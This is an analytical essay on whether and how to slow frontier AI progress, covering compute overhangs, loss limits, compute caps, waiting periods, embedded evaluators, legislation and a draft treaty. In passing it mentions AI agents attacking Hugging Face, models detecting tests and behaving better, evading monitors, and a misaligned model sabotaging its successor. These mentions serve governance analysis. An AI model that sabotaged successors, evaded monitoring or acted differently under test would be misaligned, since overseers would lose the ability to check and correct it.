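Heninger looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where a war, law or other outside event stopped a trend and rapid growth then made up the lost ground. Only land speed records came close. Nobody set a new record between 1939 and 1947, and progress was slow until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines, first for military aircraft and then for airliners. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and record speeds rose very quickly for two years but did not quite return to the old trend.

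We may not learn much about AI from this example. Few people spent much money on record-breaking cars, and someone might have used a jet engine sooner if more had been at stake.

Bans also seldom end completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences introduced a temporary ban on experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Strict guidelines replaced it the following year, and the rules are still tighter than before the ban. Heninger considers an AI overhang plausible, but thinks progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after an AI ban, if governments lifted it at all.

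Jumps after natural stalls are easier to find. Progress in optical cables paused because the next generation needed three changes at once. Once engineers had made all three, performance rose quickly and caught up with the earlier trend. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts, as new designs replaced those reaching their limits.

Heninger sets these cases aside because no outside event caused the pauses, but they are the better comparison for a capability plateau. In a plateau, developers would already be using every method that worked. But they would still have their chips, so anyone who found a new method might be able to run it on a very large scale immediately.

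### Did OpenAI have an overhang?

OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved from 2023 to 2025 but improved steeply in 2026, which resembles the history of optical cables. If gw is right that the company got its large training runs working and then applied two years of research at once, it had an overhang. Technical problems at one company would have caused that overhang, since no rule stopped OpenAI from training larger models.

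The chart Raschka asked for, of loss against training compute, would help test this. If the new models lie on the same curve as the old ones but used far more compute, stored hardware could explain the improvement. If they reached a lower loss with the same compute, better methods must have contributed. OpenAI could say when its researchers found those methods, which would help show whether the improvement came from a backlog of ideas from 2024 or from faster research in 2026. It will be hard to tell whether the loss has returned to its old trend, because the published record starts with GPT-3.5 and includes almost nothing from before the flat years.

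Even if this was an overhang, it caused no jump in OpenAI's finished models, which reinforcement learning had kept improving in the meantime. The danger of a jump is greater when every way of improving models has been on hold.

### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects language models to reach a limit but does not find this reassuring. His argument, in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (Byrnes, 2023), has these steps:

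1. Someone will eventually build AI that radically changes the world.
2. It will probably not be a language model. Byrnes does not give his full reasons, because they might help someone build it.
3. A limit on language models therefore shows only that the danger will come from elsewhere. Ten or twenty years is enough time for researchers to develop a method that hardly exists today.
4. Better algorithms are what this other method lacks. Given those, GPT-4's scale would be enough, and perhaps far less.
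5. Researchers who can't train larger models will spend more time on algorithms, so a pause on the largest training runs could bring the dangerous method closer.

Byrnes wants dangerous AI to arrive later. He thought a pause on the largest training runs would probably be good if language models were the main danger, but probably counterproductive if they were not. He would prefer that AI researchers stop publishing their most useful ideas, although he expected this to gain little time.

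He became more specific in *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), guessing that with the right algorithm, a single gaming chip could train human-level AI using a thousandth of the computing that developers used for language models in 2022. Once the new method looked at all impressive, reaching superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of work. Tens of thousands of people or organisations could then build it, so inspecting a few giant data centres would hardly help.

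Byrnes also worries about how campaigners describe the danger. Researchers looking for a replacement for language models can agree with people who dislike chatbots and present their own work as the safer alternative, even though Byrnes considers that work the most dangerous research in the field.

In June 2026 Byrnes added a note to the original essay, saying he still basically agreed with it but regretted the word "plateau". He compares language models to chess programs, which get stronger every year but will never take over the world. Language models might likewise keep improving at some things while always being bad at others that matter. On this view, Byrnes could be right even if capability scores keep rising, and people would not be safe just because the scores stopped rising.

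The argument against a pause has two weak points. First, language models may be dangerous even if they never reach Byrnes's idea of general intelligence, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face have already shown some of the risk. Second, language models may help people find the next method. Byrnes expects them to be useful in the way ordinary programming tools are, but OpenAI's researchers already credit a coding agent with helping to generate key insights about pretraining. If models can contribute that much, pausing work on better ones would also slow the search for new algorithms. Byrnes has said he is not very confident about the net effect.

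It is also uncertain how much the new method would differ from today's. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander traces language models from the neural networks of the 1950s through modern deep learning, around 2010, to the transformer, the design introduced in 2017 that they still use. He thinks human-level AI will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning. A method similar to today's might still need large data centres, and if so, a limit on large training runs would slow it too. The limit would do little to slow a method that runs on one gaming chip.

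### Displacement to other methods

A natural stall could push researchers towards new methods even harder than a pause would. A reader of Astral Codex Ten argues that researchers will not put their full effort into finding a new approach until scaling stops producing gains. In a natural stall, companies would have a strong reason to look for new methods, plenty of chips, and no rule against using them.

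Something similar may have happened on a small scale in 2024. As gains from pretraining became harder to get, companies turned to reinforcement learning, the kind of training that most worries Christiano. A rule that restricted only pretraining could also push developers toward reinforcement learning.

### Displacement to other developers

If only the more careful companies slow down, less careful ones may build the next generation of models. According to an analysis from Fudan University, a laboratory that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals without achieving its safety aims. Amodei is especially worried about authoritarian states and wants any slowdown to preserve the United States' lead.

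That lead is fairly short. In May 2026, Second Thoughts put Chinese developers about eight months behind. The usual estimate was three to six months, but Chinese models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use. The gap between American companies can be much smaller, and CA23 predicts that Anthropic's lead will be less than a month.

If all the American companies stopped, Chinese developers continuing at full speed would catch up in about eight months. But they seem to rely substantially on American models, for example to generate training data, so their progress might slow too. At half speed they would need about 16 months. Nobody has measured how much they would slow down, and with better chips or more investment they might speed up.

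A pause by the leaders would not by itself bring the followers to today's frontier any sooner, but it would mean that a follower took the next step beyond it. Chinese companies often publish their models' weights. This helps researchers, but as Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* warns, anyone can easily remove the safety features from such a model, and the weights are very hard to withdraw.

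*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports the opposite worry from some critics, that a slowdown among the largest companies could strengthen the leaders' power just as others were trying to catch up. The outcome depends largely on which companies the rules cover. A rule that held every company at its present level would protect the leaders, while a voluntary pause would give companies that didn't join it time to catch up.

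Followers would catch up during a natural plateau too, but they would reach the same limit. The danger would come when someone found a new method, because many more developers would be ready to use it immediately.

### Complacency

People who believe that AI has stopped improving may stop preparing for stronger models. Byrnes complained as early as 2023 that people treated the limits of language models as proof that AI was safe. One of his examples is Sarah Constantin's essay "Why I am not an AI doomer". Constantin agreed that human-level AI would by default kill everyone, and disputed only that it would come soon from scaling up language models.

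The disappointment with GPT-5 in August 2025 is the best-known test of whether such beliefs affect policy. Obsolete reports that *New Scientist*, *The New Yorker* and the *Financial Times* all suggested that progress might be slowing. Dave Kasten, who campaigns for AI safety, was struck by how many people in Washington were already discussing the consequences of GPT-5's "failure". Two days after the release, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "The Doomer narratives were wrong".

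Obsolete also notes that Trump soon afterwards allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 AI chips to China. But GPT-5 is unlikely to have caused this, because Nvidia had announced in mid-July, more than three weeks before the model's release, that the government had promised it the licences.

Other evidence counts against a general loss of interest. California's governor signed the state's law on frontier AI in September 2025, and the statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence followed in October. Pew found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, before GPT-5, and 52% a year later. These surveys would have missed a brief dip between them, and they did not measure what officials believed.

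After the disappointment with GPT-5, at least one careful forecaster, Redwood Research, judged that AI research was less likely to be fully automated soon. That was a reasonable response to the evidence at the time, and Redwood did not stop its safety work. The evidence that people became complacent after GPT-5 is so far mostly anecdotal. A better test would compare safety budgets, hearings and new bills before and after its release in August 2025.

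A slowdown that companies announce for safety reasons may make later progress less dangerous by drawing attention to the risks. According to Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to slow down in September 2026 made more people outside Silicon Valley and Washington alert to those risks. That attention could still fade during a long pause in which nothing went wrong.

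### Which dangers apply to which kind of stall?

| Danger | Does it count against a natural stall? | Does it count against a chosen slowdown? |
|---|---|---|
| Unused hardware | Yes, but only once someone finds a new method that can use it | Yes, especially if a pause of a year or two ends suddenly |
| Unused methods | Hardly, because developers already use whatever works | Yes, if research continues but developers can't apply the results |
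| Less safe methods | Yes, because companies would search hard for a new approach | Yes, if the rules leave other methods open |
| Less careful developers | Somewhat; they would catch up but face the same limit | Yes, if they do not have to slow down too |
| Complacency | Yes, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal | Less so, because announcing a slowdown draws attention to the risk |

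## What would it take to slow progress on purpose?

A badly planned slowdown could end in a sudden jump or leave less careful developers in the lead. To avoid this, a slowdown would need something to limit, a way to measure it, someone to check the measurements, a rule that binds developers, and rivals who take part. By December 2026, detailed proposals existed for all of these, but no US law or international treaty limited how fast companies could improve their models.

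### What to limit

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, sorts ways of slowing AI progress into three groups. Input limits reduce the resources, such as computing power, available for AI development. Safety gates let developers continue only after they meet a safety standard. Speed limits cap the amount of progress in a given period. Leicht would combine all three in sequence, but he thinks practical problems make most forms of pacing almost unworkable today.

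| What to limit | How to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing in each training run | Count the arithmetic operations | Better methods get more from the same computing |
| Pretraining loss | Score the model on unseen text before later training | It misses gains from reinforcement learning |
| Tested capability | Run benchmarks and tests for dangerous abilities | Models may notice the test, and someone has to build them first |
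| Computing for AI research | Log what each chip is doing | Companies can mislabel the work |
| AI's part in AI research | Record which models do research, and when | Outsiders can't see it without access to the company |

The computing used for training is the easiest of these to write into a rule. The EU's AI Act already places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, although it does not forbid larger models. But a fixed limit gets weaker every year as training methods improve.

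A rule based on tests could avoid this problem because it looks at what a model can do. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. Other developers hear about the result and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the capability and put safeguards in place.
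5. Work resumes once the safeguards meet an agreed standard.

The scheme would be a small burden if models turned out to be harmless, since nobody would have to stop without a specific reason. But it depends on the tests, and a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in normal use. Companies also have to build a model before anyone can test it, and by then the company may already be using agents built on it.

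### Common limits on loss

Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 uses a different measure. Developers would agree on a first limit, based on pretraining loss "and other measurements", and promise not to cross it until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would then set a second limit with its own condition, and so on. He said in a December interview, "We must establish a stopping point", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

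A limit on training would be tied to a concrete milestone. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's example of a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Pachocki expects the main current methods of checking alignment to become less reliable, and models to notice more often that they are being tested. A limit would give researchers time to find replacements before they are needed.

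Loss has an advantage over training compute because a more efficient method lowers the loss even if compute stays the same. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considers loss a much better guide than compute alone. Developers can also measure loss early, and Kaplan notes that it helps them forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Kaplan welcomed the idea but raised three objections, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 sets out in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

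The first is that loss doesn't capture the capability gained from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score (137 versus 149). A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat and give up almost nothing, because changes in training can raise a model's loss without making the model weaker. Suppose the lowest loss allowed were 0.70 and a company's new model scored 0.69. The company could adjust the training to bring the score up to 0.71, and customers might never notice the difference.

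Third, a limit that covered only pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

The last objection is serious, but Pachocki's proposal could address it, since his "other measurements" could include the results of reinforcement learning. Kaplan would keep loss as one of several measures, along with the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The two proposals are therefore closer than the exchange may suggest, though neither man has said what the numbers should be.

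Comparing different companies' models is also a problem, because the companies use different test texts and tokenizers. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into more pieces per word, so a simple comparison would put its models closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. OpenAI employees replied that correcting for this is not hard. An outside evaluator could test every company's models on the same secret text and measure the loss per character, but the companies would have to give the evaluator access to models they never release.

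In a comment on the same post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects to any rule that limits only the models companies create, because researchers would keep finding better methods and the slowdown could end suddenly if China stole them. He also doubts that anyone will soon have strong evidence that it is safe to continue. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but would rather stop all training until developers have agreed on rules.

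### Limits on AI research itself

Rules could instead slow the research that produces new models. Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. He proposes 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) cites in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself.

A waiting period limits how often AI can improve AI. If every model must wait 90 days before it helps to build the next, there can be at most about four successive improvements of this kind a year, however fast training becomes. With a 60-day wait, the maximum is six. Researchers could still use older models during the wait. At the current rate of progress, a 90-day-old model has a time horizon a little over half as long as the newest model's, so the wait would weaken AI's help without removing it.

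The rule also has to specify who must wait. If it covers only a developer's own staff, a rival might rent the new model and start using it for research on the day it comes out. Making customers wait too would prevent this, but it would also delay access for people who only want to use the model at work.

The other main proposal is a cap on the share of a company's computing that goes to making models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate it with a company that uses 66% of its computing for this. Their plan would cut that share to 20% and raise the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. Safety research and other work that does little for capabilities would also get more.

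They estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They do not think this would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to set up something more lasting.

A percentage cap would cause only a limited delay. Cutting research's share of a company's computing from 66% to 15% reduces research computing by a factor of 4.4. But if its total computing grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's has, the company will be doing as much research as before within 13 months. A cap on the absolute amount of research computing would last longer, though companies would resist it more.

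In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) argue that capping research compute would slow research immediately, while waiting periods before deployment would have more long-term and structural benefits. Ignoring politics, they would combine the two. They consider the choice close enough that people should push for whichever is clearly more feasible.

Companies may object less to a cap on research computing than to other limits because they can sell the computing they no longer use. Leicht mentions that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested moving some of Meta's computing from research to customers. Leicht also warns that input limits are easy to game.

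### Who would check?

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on AI research needs trustworthy records of how companies use their computers. A company could evade almost any such limit by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. This is true even of waiting periods, which do not mention computing.

Larsen and Dean describe a system in which a company logs every job on its chips, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long. Staff and AI models then sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 projects chosen at random from those judged not to help. An independent auditor checks the report.

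Much of the difficulty is in separating safety research from capabilities research. A tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning might be safety research, but it could also help train a stronger model. Larsen and Dean count work that does both as capabilities research, which closes a large loophole but also puts some useful safety work under the cap.

The basic version of Dean and Larsen's (2026) proposal would not hold up against a company determined to cheat. On the proposal's website, they estimate that further measures could reduce the error to about 6% even for such a company. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported using the allowed 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the limit. They want the figures included in companies' financial disclosures as soon as possible, so that executives who lied could face real penalties.

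It is hard to tell from computing records whether a model is safe, so Amodei wants embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company with roughly the same access as its employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why tests of a finished model are not enough. A badly aligned model may do harm inside the company long before its release, for instance by sabotaging its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent. And some models can tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research says tests just before release could not have caught the problem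 behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the idea, but the attack supports its argument.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even evaluators with access may achieve little if they have too few resources or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators test them and publish the results. For example, a developer might claim that its monitors cover every agent with access to the training code, and an evaluator could look for an agent they miss.

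Bank supervision is a model, but it can also fail. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough, although they were public officials with legal powers. Evaluators who are at an AI company by invitation have no such powers. Anthropic removed the most informative evidence from METR's report, which shows how much a company can still control what the public learns.

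Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three figures that embedded evaluators could monitor: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee a company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic has published a first set of its own figures. They would be more useful if every leading company reported them the same way.

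### Amodei's plan

Amodei's essay of September 2026 combines these ideas in three steps, though companies and governments would not have to take them strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company lets outside evaluators in. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
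3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to check that everyone complies.

In November he added five principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models and submit to mandatory tests and audits. They would also have to accept embedded evaluators and observe the waiting period before using a new model for AI research. Under the fifth principle, pacing, serious safety problems could delay or stop a model's release.

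Competition law is an obstacle to the second step of the September plan. Amodei writes that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. The US Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to improve their products more slowly could look like one. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to delay the development of pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing.

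A good motive does not reliably protect an agreement to limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The engineers' society argued that competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable.

Companies have some ways around this. Each can limit itself independently, which is how Kaplan describes the use of loss, but then no company is obliged to continue. The Justice Department can state that it does not intend to challenge a particular plan, but private parties could still sue. The safest solution is a law that sets the same limit for everyone, because the companies would then not need an agreement with one another.

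### Laws, promises and a lawsuit

The United States has so far relied mostly on voluntary commitments. Leading companies signed a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These measures could help verify a slowdown but do not require one.

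Three major proposals in Congress go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Relevance to a slowdown |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Allows the government to block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
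| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

An approval rule that applies only to releases would leave a large gap, since a company could keep using an unapproved model for its own research. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to limiting the speed of AI progress, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold in that time, from about 27 hours to about five months of full-time work.

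The politics of AI regulation may soon change. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, but Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each house.

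California may move sooner. On 8 December a state senator, Josh Becker, introduced SB 27, a bill that would cap research computing and impose a waiting period on new models. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would take effect in April 2027 and apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. During the waiting period, a developer could test a new model, keep training it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier research. Lifland and colleagues think the bill could meaningfully slow AI development, but they advised one of its sponsors, so their assessment is not independent.

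A federal law could cancel state rules like these. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states may exceed, he wrote in a post covered by 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He was answering critics of Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal law, and admitted that the draft's clause overriding state laws was too broad.

Some campaigners have gone to court instead. Public Citizen and other non-profits have sued in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). The non-profits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

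A court order could bind all five companies at once, without a vote in Congress. But judges would have to treat the development of a whole technology as an unfair business practice, which would be a very broad reading of a consumer law. They also have no authority over developers in China. The suit might make executives more cautious about discussing the dangers in public.

### Could the United States slow down before China does?

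In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks the United States could slow its frontier AI development. He estimates that it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and considers this more important than a research lead of a few months. More computing power lets a country run more AI researchers and more experiments, and use more AI in its economy.

Suppose every American company limited capabilities research to 15% of its computing, while Chinese companies continued to use 66%, the share in Larsen and Dean's example. The United States would have nine units of computing for every one in China, so it would still devote about twice as much to this research, 1.35 units against 0.66. This comparison favors the United States, because its computing is divided among competing companies, while China might pool its own. Parrack considers this objection and the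 possibility that American export controls on chips fail.

American limits might also slow Chinese companies, which rely partly on American models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that these companies would have less valuable research to steal. This would help only until they caught up, after which a longer slowdown would need their agreement.

### What an agreement with China would need

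Neither government would rely on the other's word, so each would need a way to detect cheating. Advanced chips are the obvious thing to watch, because very few companies can make them and running large numbers of them takes a lot of electricity. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, with their servers and cooling, draw around 140 megawatts, enough to power more than 100,000 American homes.

Inspectors would first have to count the chips, using factory and sales records, and locate them. Small errors would matter. If a country had 2 million H100s and inspectors accounted for 99% of them, the missing 20,000 could carry out 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks at ordinary efficiency. China also makes some of its own AI chips, so American sales records would not be enough.

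Then someone would have to check what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit described one method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on, and developers would keep records of every large training run. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and ask the developer to show that the snapshots match the records. If a developer were misusing 1% of its chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, however many chips it had. The sample would not include chips that the developer had never declared, so the count has to come first.

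Both countries would also have to protect secrets. An inspector who can see how a company trains its models might pass on its methods, and the data centre being inspected might also do military work. An agreement would therefore need inspection devices that both sides trust and limits on what inspectors can take away. It would also need a procedure for dealing with suspected hidden sites.

Talks are far from this stage. When Trump hosted a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline helps after an incident, but it does not limit anything. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963 but did not sign their first agreement to limit nuclear missiles until 1972.

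Some people doubt that the great powers should decide this alone. *the limits of a coalition of democracies*, an essay published by the Toda Peace Institute, agrees with Amodei about the scale of the risk but finds coordination among democracies insufficient. It calls for a UN General Assembly process to work out how to verify limits, drawing on experience from arms control. A body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. The countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in setting the standards. This would give more people a say, though a larger body might take longer to agree.

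### A draft treaty for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, wants a halt and has drafted a treaty for one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The halt would last until people could develop more advanced AI safely, and they could keep using existing models in the meantime.

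The draft has these main parts:

- **Training.** Members ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, and any later training of an existing model above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring.
- **Chips.** Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips must keep it in a facility that inspectors can monitor. Members also monitor the production of new chips.
- **Research.** Members ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.
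- **Enforcement.** Members share intelligence, protect whistleblowers and inspect suspicious sites. They can also act against countries that try to build superintelligence outside the treaty.

The training limit of 10²⁴ operations is very low by current standards. Chinchilla, from 2022, took about 6 × 10²³, so a developer could train something slightly larger than Chinchilla but nothing like GPT-4. People who stayed below the chip limit could hardly break the training limit by accident, because 16 H100s at ordinary efficiency would need about five years to carry out that many operations.

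Scher and colleagues include the ban on research because better methods could undermine any limit on computing. It is also the hardest part to enforce, because inspectors can find a data centre by its electricity use but a researcher can work out a new algorithm on paper. A ban would require governments to decide which ideas are too dangerous to study, a power they could abuse to silence critics or protect favoured companies. If Byrnes is right that a single gaming chip could be enough for some future method, the chip limit would not stop that method either.

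MIRI's team believes the agreement would have been technically sufficient if countries had adopted it in 2025, but acknowledges that they lacked the political will and that later advances could make it less effective. The agreement would also delay any benefits of stronger AI for a long time. Its supporters accept this because they think superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Someone who puts that risk at 1% would have much less reason to accept either the delay or the inspections.

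### Is a slowdown unworkable or harmful?

Opponents of a deliberate slowdown can make a strong practical case. Every measure has a loophole, the companies hold the most useful evidence, and a law may take longer to pass than a new model takes to build. A slowdown that careful companies obeyed and others evaded could be worse than none. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely.

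In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei tends to assert without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei's case for pacing AI progress rather than stopping it completely depends partly on that belief.

Leicht agrees that a pause would be a blunder and that pacing is hard, but he expects politicians to try to slow AI soon anyway, after another incident or a sudden advance. If nobody has prepared a workable method by then, they may shut down a company or ban all new models. People who want AI to advance quickly could therefore have a reason to support moderate speed limits now. Slower progress might also reduce the need for strict safety rules.

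This argument assumes that politicians will eventually act. If they don't, preparing the tools still takes few resources, but using them would delay useful products for a benefit that is hard to measure. Opponents can reasonably ask for a date or a test that would end the limits. Pachocki's milestones would provide one, but a simple cap on computing would not.

### Who should set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that nothing about its future is inevitable, but he does not think the industry should regulate itself. In his view, technology "bends toward money" unless regulation changes the incentives.

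Karpf points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race when Amodei called for slowing it down, and that the company was about to sell shares to the public. A limit that keeps every company near its current position suits the leader. This does not show that Amodei is insincere, but Karpf's argument applies even if he is sincere, because an honest executive still has to answer to investors and is likely to find rules that help the company more convincing than rules that hurt it.

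The record so far gives him some support. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed the loss limits, Anthropic's chief science officer proposed the alternatives, and Anthropic drafted its own text for a federal law. Companies have to be involved because they know most about how their models work, and outsiders can't inspect things they don't know about. But companies could supply the measurements while a public regulator set the limits and decided when developers may cross them. The regulator would need enough expert staff to challenge the companies' figures, and it would have to hire many of those experts from the same small field the companies hire from.

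## Should one company slow down if its rivals do not?

No law yet requires the leading developers to slow down together, so each must decide for itself whether to do so. A company that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and influence, and its rivals may build the same dangerous models a few weeks later. Whether slowing down is worth these losses depends mostly on how rivals respond and how much one company's restraint reduces the danger.

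### A race between two developers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two equally advanced developers, A and B, must each choose whether to race or slow down. If both slow down, each earns 5 points. If both race, they spend more and earn 4 each. If only one races, it earns 9 and the other earns 1. Both would lose 100 points in a catastrophe, whoever caused it, and the more they race, the more likely a catastrophe becomes.

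| Choices | Profit (A, B) | Chance of catastrophe | Profit minus expected harm (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 5, 5 | 2% | 3, 3 |
| A slows down, B races | 1, 9 | 8% | −7, 1 |
| A races, B slows down | 9, 1 | 8% | 1, −7 |
| Both race | 4, 4 | 10% | −6, −6 |

If the developers care only about profit, A should race whatever B does, because racing earns it 9 instead of 5 if B slows down, and 4 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and earn 4 each, although each would have earned 5 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

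Once the payoffs include the catastrophe, A should slow down if B does (3 against 1) but should still race if B races (−6 against −7). With these numbers, A should slow down if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will too. Two developers who both fear a catastrophe may therefore race only because neither trusts the other to slow down.

The answer depends heavily on the 8% risk that remains when only one developer slows down. If A's restraint alone cut the risk from 10% to 6.5%, A should slow down whatever B did. But if A believes that B is reckless and that leaving B in front would raise the risk to 12%, A should slow down only if it is more than 71% sure that B will too. A company that considers itself safer than its rivals will therefore find it hard to justify slowing down alone.

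Restraint is easier to justify if the developers play several rounds and B can see what A does. If A slows down for one round while B races, A loses one point. If B then follows, A gains nine points in the next round, so slowing down is worthwhile if B has more than about a one-in-nine chance of following. A developer that cared only about profit would lose three points at first and gain one in each later round, so it would need more than three further rounds to come out ahead, even if it were certain that B would follow.

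In practice there are more than two developers, and they can't see inside each other's data centres. If five rivals each had an independent 80% chance of slowing down too, all five would do so only about a third of the time. The prospect of later rounds is also a weaker incentive to cooperate near the end of a race, because a developer that expects to win outright has little reason to care what its rivals do next.

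### What Anthropic did alone

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced several steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law or for its rivals. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research to make future models more capable. Parekh notes that staff can still use the model for safety and security work, and that Amodei describes the steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

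Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wants to use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. No specific incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees are moving from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams to safety projects. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its programs for detecting misuse improve.

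In Lifland's model, if Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait while AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of very wide distributions.

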